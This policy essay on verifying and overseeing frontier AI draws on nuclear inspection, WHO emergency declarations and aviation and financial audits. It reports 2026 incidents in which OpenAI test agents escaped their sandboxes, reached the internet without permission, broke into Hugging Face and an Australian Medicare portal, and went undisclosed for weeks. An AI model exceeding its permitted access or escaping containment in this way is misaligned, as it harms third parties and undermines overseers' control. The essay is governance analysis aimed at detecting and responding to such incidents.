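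A training run leaves less evidence than uranium enrichment does. Inspectors at Yongbyon could work out years later when plutonium had been separated, but nobody can tell by examining a chip whether it trained a banned model last month or forecast the weather. So somebody must record the work while it happens. A developer could save its data and intermediate versions of the model, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on a computer they trusted and check whether the results matched. They would then compare the total declared work with what the sensors recorded, which is the nearest AI equivalent of calculating material unaccounted for (MUF).

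Small measurement errors also matter. A site with 10,000 H100s can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. If inspectors cannot account for a tenth of that, the missing chip-hours could hide a run of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at the chips' full rated speed, more than twice the level at which the MIRI draft prohibits training. At full speed, 2,000 H100s could reach the MIRI limit in about six days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working for several months, so checking compliance with a strict treaty would need finer measurement than they studied. A developer could also obtain a copy of a partly trained model, finish training it, and truthfully declare only the computation it had added.

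The comparison with uranium fails most clearly for the models themselves. If somebody takes 25 kilograms of uranium out of a store, the store has 25 kilograms less. A model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so no stocktaking could detect the copy. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training, takes up a terabyte at one byte each. Anyone with access could copy it over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can count the copies.

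Inspectors could still confirm that the model they tested was the one in use by comparing the cryptographic hashes of the two files. A hash is a short code that in practice changes if any part of the file changes. Inspectors would have to trust the computer that calculated the hashes. Running a model for millions of users takes many chips, so the chip register could help find a stolen copy in heavy use, but not one that a few people used for a cyberattack.

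Identifying a model does not reveal whether it is dangerous. Like the MIRI draft, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore uses the size of training runs as a proxy for danger. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model was trained with fewer than some number of operations does not show that the limit was the right one. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because 25 kilograms of uranium-235 has the same significance everywhere and in every year, whereas better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of training can produce.

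Internal incident records, mostly logs, transcripts and what staff remember, are the easiest of the four to examine and the easiest to destroy. Copying helps the inspector here, because a developer can automatically send logs to a store it does not control, as aircraft record flight data in a box built to survive a crash. The technology is ordinary, but obliging companies to use it is difficult.

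In 2023 Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and several colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory that would collect incident reports without regulating anyone. It would be modelled on the UN's climate panel, and would keep a standard database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems, and publish an annual report. The UN's scientific panel on AI now writes an annual report, but nobody runs a global database of companies' own incident records. An observatory would suit a coordinator well, although its staff could not tell what companies had left out of their reports.

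### What outsiders can see today

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models that companies gave them shortly before release. In September, Amodei said Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as an employee, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Evaluators would be able to examine a model during training and report incidents.

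Anthropic began in October with METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and share their conclusions (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. The terms differ considerably, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

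| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of the chemical and biological section of one risk report | Findings only with Anthropic's approval |
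| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This is a serious limit for an inspector, since interviews are among the few verification methods that work today. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of what Altman had pledged. METR's work at OpenAI will initially concentrate on the company's largest training run to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

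Access of this kind can reveal things that outsiders would not otherwise know. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. It objected, among other things, to a survey of how people used the models, because the sample was small and such surveys are hard to calibrate. In November, after examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The estimate was uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, but it included benchmark scores for unreleased models, which outsiders could not have used without such access.

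The same report shows the drawback of redaction. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would increase the danger by helping others go faster. He may be right, but the public has to take the company's word for it. An official who could read the full version and say whether each redaction was justified would largely solve this problem without publishing anything useful to a competitor.

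The companies also choose their evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator is Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will be paid by it for the evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should do this job. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies.

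Governments also have some say over nuclear inspectors, because they can reject individuals the IAEA proposes to send. In 2023 Iran used this right to exclude about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. But the IAEA employs all its inspectors, and a state cannot replace them with its own contractors. Access at Anthropic and OpenAI is weak in the same way as Iran's Additional Protocol, because the party under inspection agreed to it voluntarily and can end it.

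### The least access that would do

A coordinator could usefully spread warnings with only confidential incident reports, the evaluators' published findings, and a right to ask companies written questions and make public any failure to answer. The coordinator would still not know whether a company had reported everything.

An inspecting official would need more, but not access to everything a company owns. The official would start with the register of chips and training runs included in the mandate, and could check it against chip makers' sales records without relying on the developers. The register would still miss small hidden sites, so the official could honestly vouch only for frontier-scale work.

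The official would also need a few people inside each frontier developer, with roughly the access METR has at Anthropic. They would have to be the official's employees, and the company should not be able to remove them because their presence became inconvenient. Customer data could stay off limits unless an incident involved customers. Placing six people at each of ten developers would take 60 people, far fewer than the IAEA has as inspectors.

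Those staff would need to interview employees in private and use what they heard without the company's confirmation. National law would have to protect the employees who talked to them. Incident logs would go automatically to a store outside the company's control and stay there for, say, two years, so that they still exist when inspectors arrive after an accident.

Finally, the official would need the right to publish a conclusion without the company's approval, including that the facts were not available. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, which would give the developer or state a reason to open its records even when the official could not prove any other violation. A developer that refused could still hide what it was doing, as Iran has, but it could not claim that an inspector had cleared it.

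## Whether one person could declare an emergency

An official who has the facts must still decide when they amount to an emergency, often before everyone agrees. The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has had the legal power to make that judgement since 2007. The power comes from the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that had 196 member states when governments amended it in 2024.

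### How the WHO declares an emergency

The process usually starts with a national government. A chart by PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, shows that each state runs a focal point, an office the WHO can reach at any hour. When health officials see an unusual outbreak, they ask whether it is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

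A government worried about its tourist trade may prefer not to report an outbreak, so the WHO can also act on news reports and tips from doctors. It asks the government to confirm them, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. If the government turns down an offer of help, the WHO can tell other countries what it knows.

The director-general then calls an Emergency Committee of experts, chosen from a standing list, to consider whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, defines this as an extraordinary event that endangers other states by spreading across borders and may need a coordinated international response. The director-general makes the final decision, and can go against the committee's advice and the wishes of the country concerned.

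A declaration has modest legal effects. It allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. The American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2024) notes that these cannot come before a declaration. They are "non-binding advice", in the wording that PAHO reproduces, and lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. A state that goes much further, for example by refusing entry to everyone from an affected country, must give the WHO its reasons. The WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot punish it.

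### Four outbreaks

The director-general was given the power to declare an emergency in response to SARS, a lung disease that spread from southern China in 2003. The Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, but the WHO, led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, issued travel advice anyway. On 2 April it told people to postpone unnecessary trips to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong, and on 23 April it added Toronto, Beijing and the Chinese province of Shanxi. Visitor arrivals in Hong Kong in May were about two-thirds lower than a year earlier, though fear of the disease would have kept many people away without the advice. Canada protested, and the WHO lifted its advice on Toronto within a week. The outbreak ended in July after 774 deaths. Governments wrote the power into the Regulations in 2005, and added the committee and the duty to consult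 the affected state as checks on it.

The WHO was too timid about declaring an emergency over Ebola in 2014. Guinea reported its outbreak in March, and by June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that the epidemic was out of control. Internal emails later obtained by the Associated Press show senior WHO staff worrying that West African governments would take a declaration as a hostile act. Margaret Chan, then director-general, waited until 8 August to declare an emergency, when nearly 1,000 people had died. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, called the delay unjustifiable. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. Critics had accused the WHO of exaggerating the 2009 flu pandemic, which probably made it more cautious. Chan could legally have declared the emergency alone, but she needed the cooperation of the governments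 that a declaration would hurt.

In January 2020 the committee on COVID-19 met for two days and split almost evenly. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, did not declare an emergency until it met again a week later, on 30 January. By then the WHO knew of 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them outside China. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded that he could have acted a week earlier. The panel criticized the response in February much more harshly, because most governments did little that month. Many acted only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations.

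Tedros declared mpox an emergency without his committee's support, which no director-general had done before. The committee advised against a declaration in June 2022 and met again on 21 July, when by his account nine members were against and six in favour. He declared the emergency two days later, with about 16,000 cases reported from 75 countries. Cases began to fall in August, though more because of vaccination and changes in behaviour among the men most at risk than because of the declaration. Rich countries held most of the vaccine, and the African countries where mpox had circulated for decades received almost none that year.

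States have followed the recommendations when it suited them. In 2014 Pakistan began requiring polio vaccination certificates from people leaving the country, as Chan had recommended. During the Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of WHO members imposed travel bans or other measures that she had not recommended, according to Stocking's panel. On 31 January 2020, a day after Tedros advised against restricting travel, the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, and dozens of other countries also restricted travel. Ignoring the WHO was not always a mistake, since early border closures probably helped some island states, including New Zealand, keep COVID-19 out.

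Governments amended the Regulations at the World Health Assembly in June 2024. Stocking's panel had wanted an intermediate level of alert below a full emergency, but the amendments created a level above it, the "pandemic emergency". Amendments bind every member state that does not reject them by a deadline. The United States, which was already leaving the WHO, rejected these in July 2025. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called their wording "vague and broad", according to CGTN's *U.S. rejects amended WHO health regulations* (2025). Italy and Israel also rejected them. The amendments took effect for most other members that September.

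This history suggests that states will let one person declare an emergency if the declaration does not bind them, and that who declares it matters less than what governments have prepared to do when that happens.

### The Hugging Face break-in

AI has no equivalent procedure, but two incidents in 2026 suggest what one could have achieved. In the first, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and the two early warnings come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The last two columns assume the mandates and access described earlier for each version of the post.

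| Date in 2026 | What happened | A coordinator | An inspecting official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission | Would not have known unless OpenAI volunteered it | Could have learned of it from staff inside OpenAI and asked for better isolation |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | Would not have known unless OpenAI volunteered it | Could have questioned the decision or ordered a pause |
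| 8 to 13 July | The main attack ran, and peaked from 11 July | Could have heard from Hugging Face in the last day or two | Could have stopped it only by noticing what OpenAI had missed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | Could have warned other platforms and asked developers to check their logs | Could have required the checks and compared the results |
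| 20 to 21 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible and said so the next day | Could have passed on technical lessons | Could have paused similar tests at every developer |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs | Could have circulated the findings | Could have done its own investigation weeks earlier |

The first two rows look like the best argument for inspectors, though not a conclusive one. OpenAI's own specialists saw the alert on 27 June and decided that the test did not need to stop, and an inspector sitting beside them might well have agreed. But the inspector would have had less reason to want the test finished, and might have connected the alert with the finding from May.

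The four days after 16 July are a stronger case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the attack and said the company had told law enforcement, but the company did not know which model the attackers were using. On 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. If a coordinator had asked OpenAI that day whether the agents were its own, OpenAI could honestly have answered that it had no reason to think so. An official with the power to inspect could have made every frontier developer check its records against Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 events.

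The search might have prevented further damage. According to Axios, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the company's own cloud systems on 19 July. If a search had identified the source by 18 July, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to stop its agents before the break-in.

Public monitoring added little information. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a database that software compiles from press reports, is dated 20 July and attributes the attack only to an autonomous agent. An official could use such a database to count incidents, but could not learn more from it than journalists already know.

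The outside investigation came late. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood, another group that studies AI safety, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, whereas an inspecting official would have chosen which dates to examine. The public still depends on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June, which fell outside that period.

### The Medicare portal

The second incident is an intrusion that Australian prime minister Albanese announced in September. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers called the impact minor.

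No official of either kind could realistically have known in June, because OpenAI did not know. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which drew on government emails and messages tabled in parliament. A few inspectors inside the company would not have found one small intrusion among those runs any faster, but they could have noticed the entry in August and asked who had told the Australians.

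OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after its team recorded the incident. The weakness in the portal remained throughout that time. A coordinator whom developers could tell in confidence might have shortened the delay, but only if OpenAI had chosen to report the incident. An inspecting official could have insisted that OpenAI report it.

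The next delay happened in Australia, where OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public and staff saw it about 36 hours later. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and its national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it on 19 September. An international coordinator could keep a list of duty contacts, like the WHO's focal points, which would have prevented much of this delay at almost no cost.

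Australians learned of the incident on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But on 18 September the security chief at the government's own Services Australia planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to make anything public without mutual consent. He had a respectable reason, since announcing a weakness before fixing related ones can invite attacks. Because both the developer and the victim had reasons for silence, an official who needed the consent of either would often say nothing.

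### Deadlines for reporting

Several laws already require companies to report some AI failures or cyberattacks. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, summarised the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. CounselStack, a legal database, reproduces the text of California's SB 53, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act. The other European figure comes from a Russian news item, *ЕС вводит правило 24 часов для сообщения о киберугрозах* (2026), and the one for American listed companies from CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

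| Rule | Who reports | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | AI companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | 24 hours, for weaknesses that attackers are already using |
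| US securities rules | Public companies | Four business days after deciding that a cyber incident matters to investors |

What counts as an incident matters more than the deadlines. Jonathan Snow, an official in the California governor's emergency office, told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research group, found it "far from clear" whether the attack would trigger the state laws in California, New York or Illinois. New York's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. By that standard, an agent could read a ministry's files for months and no one would have to report it.

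European law did better. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen an AI law that the company once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

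A shorter reporting deadline would have helped much more with the Medicare portal than with the OpenAI incident. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July and announced this on 21 July. Even a 24-hour rule would have gained nothing, because the deadline runs from when a company discovers the incident. A duty to report near misses would have gained much more. If the alert of 27 June had counted as one, a 72-hour rule would have produced a report by 30 June, eight days before the main attack began. For the Medicare portal, a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have meant that Canberra knew by 15 August instead of 10 September. Even under California's 15-day deadline, it would have known two weeks sooner.

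GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, recommends that incident reporting cover near misses and failures during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents, rules on which data developers must keep, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early. Internal use matters because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI had never released.

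### Designing an AI alarm

The reporting duty should start when a developer first has good reason to suspect an incident, because waiting for confirmation would delay the report. Seventy-two hours would be a reasonable deadline for most reports, and 24 hours for incidents still going on. The first report could be a few lines long, with a fuller one to follow.

Emergency declarations would soon be useless if the official made one for every report. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account that puts AI incidents since July in the tens of thousands. Even 20,000 a year would be about 55 a day. The official could filter reports with a version of the WHO's four questions. For AI, these might be whether an incident caused serious harm or nearly did, whether the developer had thought the model incapable of it, whether similar models could do the same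 elsewhere, and whether it affected another country. Developers would report any incident with at least two yes answers to the official. The Hugging Face incident would get a yes on at least the first three questions. The Medicare incident would probably get a yes on the second and fourth, so the official would hear of it, but without serious harm it would not be an emergency.

Those questions deal with things that have already gone wrong, while a capability threshold would give an earlier warning because it depends on what a model can do. Governments might agree, for example, that a model crosses the threshold when it can break into a well-defended network without human help in more than a fixed share of standard tests. The developer would then have to tell the official and test the model only in stricter isolation, whether or not it planned to release the model. Choosing the share would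 cause most of the argument. If it were too low, ordinary security tools would cross the threshold, and if it were too high, the first warning might be another break-in. Testers would also have to revise the share as models improved, much as the limits on training in the MIRI draft would have to keep falling.

One named person should decide whether to declare an emergency. Chan's delay and Tedros's first hesitation are reasons to give that person a deadline, and mpox is a reason not to leave the final decision to a committee. The official could convene a small panel of experts within a day of a serious report, hear its advice, and decide within two days. The official would publish the reasons for the decision and the panel's vote, so that a timid refusal would be as visible as a rash alarm. A lower level of alert, of the kind Stocking's panel wanted, would let the official warn regulators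 and companies without declaring an emergency. Such a warning would have been easy to justify on 16 July, when the attacker was unidentified and at large and nobody had claimed it. A full emergency would have been harder to defend once OpenAI had identified its agents and was containing them.

A coordinator's declaration would bring governments into a meeting within days and oblige them to say what they were doing. An inspecting official's declaration could also start the thirty-day pause in the mandate above. Either declaration should lapse unless the official renews it with fresh reasons, as the WHO's recommendations do.

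Governments and developers would need to agree on their responses before any alarm is raised. Each government would name a contact who can be reached at night. Each frontier developer would commit to preserving its logs, searching them for its own agents, and stopping comparable tests until it knew whether those agents were involved. Defenders would need prior approval to use capable models, since the safety filters that held Hugging Face back could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Poorer countries would need help with all of this. The Regulations, in the text published by the Council of the EU, gave states five years to build the capacity to detect and report outbreaks, and most missed the original 2012 deadline. A yearly drill with a made-up incident would identify contacts who had left their jobs and unattended inboxes like the one in Canberra.

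## How the official would work with national regulators

An official who declared an emergency would depend on national regulators to act on it. As of December 2026, their powers differ widely, and some of the governments that matter most have no regulator for frontier models.

### The counterparts

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

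The Office starts by requesting information from companies. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for makers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for roughly what others call frontier models. If the answers are inadequate, the Act lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts, who can ask for the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this process by sending the Office a formal alert. The EU could give a global official the same right to send alerts by amending one law, which would be much easier than negotiating a treaty.

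So far the Office has only asked questions. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic a further set about agents that had escaped from their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

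Any case would have to overcome the Act's research exemptions, since the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, Europe's regulator will have little authority over internal research, where the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

The Office also relies heavily on what companies tell it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three campaign groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. An official who carried out inspections could make those checks, with the AI Office providing the legal force that the official lacked.

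The United States has no equivalent. Six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force cannot fine anyone. California, Illinois and New York have their own laws on frontier developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, far less than the EU's maximum fine for a large developer.

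The United States can already restrict a frontier model within days. On 12 June Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a federal directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The government had raised a possible security problem, which Anthropic did not think justified the step. Macron welcomed the admission that such models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist". An international official would be asking Washington to use this power for other countries' benefit as well as its own.

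China's main counterpart would be the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public, and regulators can order them to suspend a service. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so approval is weak evidence that a model could not be used to attack a network. The rules also exclude systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, a gap similar to the one that concerns the Commission.

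Britain's AI Security Institute has the opposite problem, because its testers are skilled but depend on developers for access. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise at Macron's meeting in November, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, promoted her country's institute there and stressed that states might monitor models in different ways. The institutes in the International Network could therefore tell the official what a model can do, but most would have to ask another part of their government to act on the findings.

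### Why bank supervisors find it easier

Gabriela Ramos, the former OECD official, thinks this mismatch is the main obstacle. She argued in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision works because its members have roughly the same mandate and responsibilities, and that AI has no equivalent group. Few countries have an AI ministry, and she said those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies.

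The Basel Committee has no legal authority. Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold against losses, and each jurisdiction writes them into its own rules. Most members already examine banks at home, so they can agree more easily, know what a proposed standard would involve, and can do much of the work of applying it. They also grade one another, but they can't make a government accept the criticism. In 2014 the committee's reviewers found the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept the main exemption they had objected to.

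The EU's AI Office can investigate and fine. A single EU law required member states to name authorities of their own, which gave Europe a set of peer regulators. Those authorities share the work on prohibited uses, which have included "nudification" apps since 2 December and can bring fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Representatives of the member states meet in an AI Board, which held its tenth meeting in November.

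Outside Europe, she is largely right. A global meeting of AI regulators today would bring together a European enforcer, a British tester, a White House adviser and a Chinese internet regulator, and each could promise only what their own job allowed. Many countries would have nobody suitable to send. Chesterman and Hall wrote that most states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI meaningfully and will import rules made elsewhere. The agency they propose would help governments build that capacity but would not license every model.

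The official would probably have to help create national counterparts before coordinating them. A founding agreement could require every member to name one authority with the right to demand information, commission tests and suspend products. This need not be a new ministry, and one country might use its telecoms regulator while another uses its cybersecurity agency. Such an arrangement would follow a principle that Ramos takes from anti-bribery law and calls "functional equivalence", meaning that different legal approaches should deliver comparable outcomes.

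### Four working models

Aviation has the longest-standing division of work between states and an international body. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state licenses its own airlines and pilots and certifies the aircraft on its register. Other states recognise those certificates as long as they meet minimum standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Since 1999 ICAO has audited national regulators, but not the airlines themselves. Its auditors check whether a country has the necessary laws, enough qualified inspectors, and a working system for licensing and fixing problems. If they find a serious danger and the state does not correct it in time, ICAO publishes the finding.

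Publishing audit findings can put pressure on a national regulator, as it did in Thailand. ICAO auditors found in 2015 that the Thai regulator had not properly checked the airlines it licensed. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, ICAO published a red flag in June, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating in December. Thailand created a new regulator and recertified its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the flag in October 2017. ICAO had not ordered any airline to stop flying, but other governments did not want to admit planes from airlines that had not been properly checked.

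The Boeing 737 MAX shows the limits of auditing regulators. Many regulators relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft and let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China grounded the plane first, and the American regulator followed two days later, once most of the world had acted. An audit can reveal that a regulator has too few inspectors, but it is much less likely to catch a respected regulator's mistake about a new design. Because the leading AI developers are American and Chinese, the official would most need to check the US and Chinese governments, which are also the hardest to embarrass.

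The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty and relies more on public pressure. It publishes recommendations, and teams of experts from other countries visit each member, examine its laws, and judge whether they work in practice. Regional bodies do the same for most of the rest of the world. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" and agree to an action plan. A few, such as North Korea and Iran, are on a "black list", and FATF asks its members to take measures against them.

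Banks read these lists and charge more, or ask more questions, when they deal with a listed country. In 2021 the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. To get off it, the government worked through 34 items in two action plans, and its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States accuse him of planning the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

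FATF treats powerful members more gently. Its 2016 review gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on identifying companies' real owners, but FATF did not put the country on the list. An AI version would need private firms that, like the banks, would charge more or refuse business because of a bad assessment. Insurers and cloud providers could do this, although the largest cloud providers also build or fund frontier models.

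A smaller problem for any AI official would be that most international bodies decide by consensus, which lets a government block a report about itself. The working group of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, avoids this by adopting assessments by consensus minus one, so the country under review can argue against its assessment but cannot veto it. Ramos wants an AI institution to have an independent technical body that works in the same way.

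A British case shows what this rule can do. In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems and its sales to Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The working group investigated Britain's conduct and in 2008 publicly criticised it for failing to modernise its bribery laws. Parliament passed a much tougher law in 2010. The pressure worked partly because British lawyers and politicians already wanted reform. The group could not reopen the BAE case, and it could not stop Trump from ordering a pause in enforcing America's foreign bribery law in February 2025.

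*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, combines parts of these systems. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or models. A country would be certified if its rules and enforcement met agreed minimum standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chain included AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling those countries AI chips. Governments would therefore have a commercial reason to regulate well, and the international body would need to audit only regulators, which are far fewer than the companies they supervise.

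Nobody has tried this kind of certification for AI. The closest test is perhaps the EU's system for personal data, under which the Commission decides whether another country protects data well enough for companies to send it there freely. The EU's highest court struck down the arrangement for the United States in 2015 and again in 2020. Each time the Commission negotiated a replacement, and companies mostly kept sending data in the meantime. Japan, by contrast, accepted extra safeguards to win approval in 2019. The prospect of certification changed Japan's behaviour, but Europe found it very hard to do without data transfers to the United States.

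### An official who could overrule the state

All four models leave the final order to national authorities. The High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina is a rare exception. The Dayton agreement created the post in 1995 to oversee the civilian side of the peace settlement. In 1997, at a conference in Bonn, the governments supervising the peace declared that the High Representative could impose binding decisions when local politicians failed to agree, and could remove officials who obstructed the peace agreement.

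High Representatives have used these "Bonn powers" hundreds of times. Some decisions were practical and popular, such as the introduction in 1998 of a common car licence plate that did not reveal which part of the country a driver came from, so people could cross the old front lines with less fear. Others were drastic. Wolfgang Petritsch dismissed 22 officials in one day in 1999, and Paddy Ashdown removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in 2004 for failing to help catch suspected war criminals. The officials he removed could not appeal to a court. In 2005 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, objected to this and recommended that a panel of independent lawyers review such decisions. The appeal clause in an inspecting official's mandate would address the same complaint.

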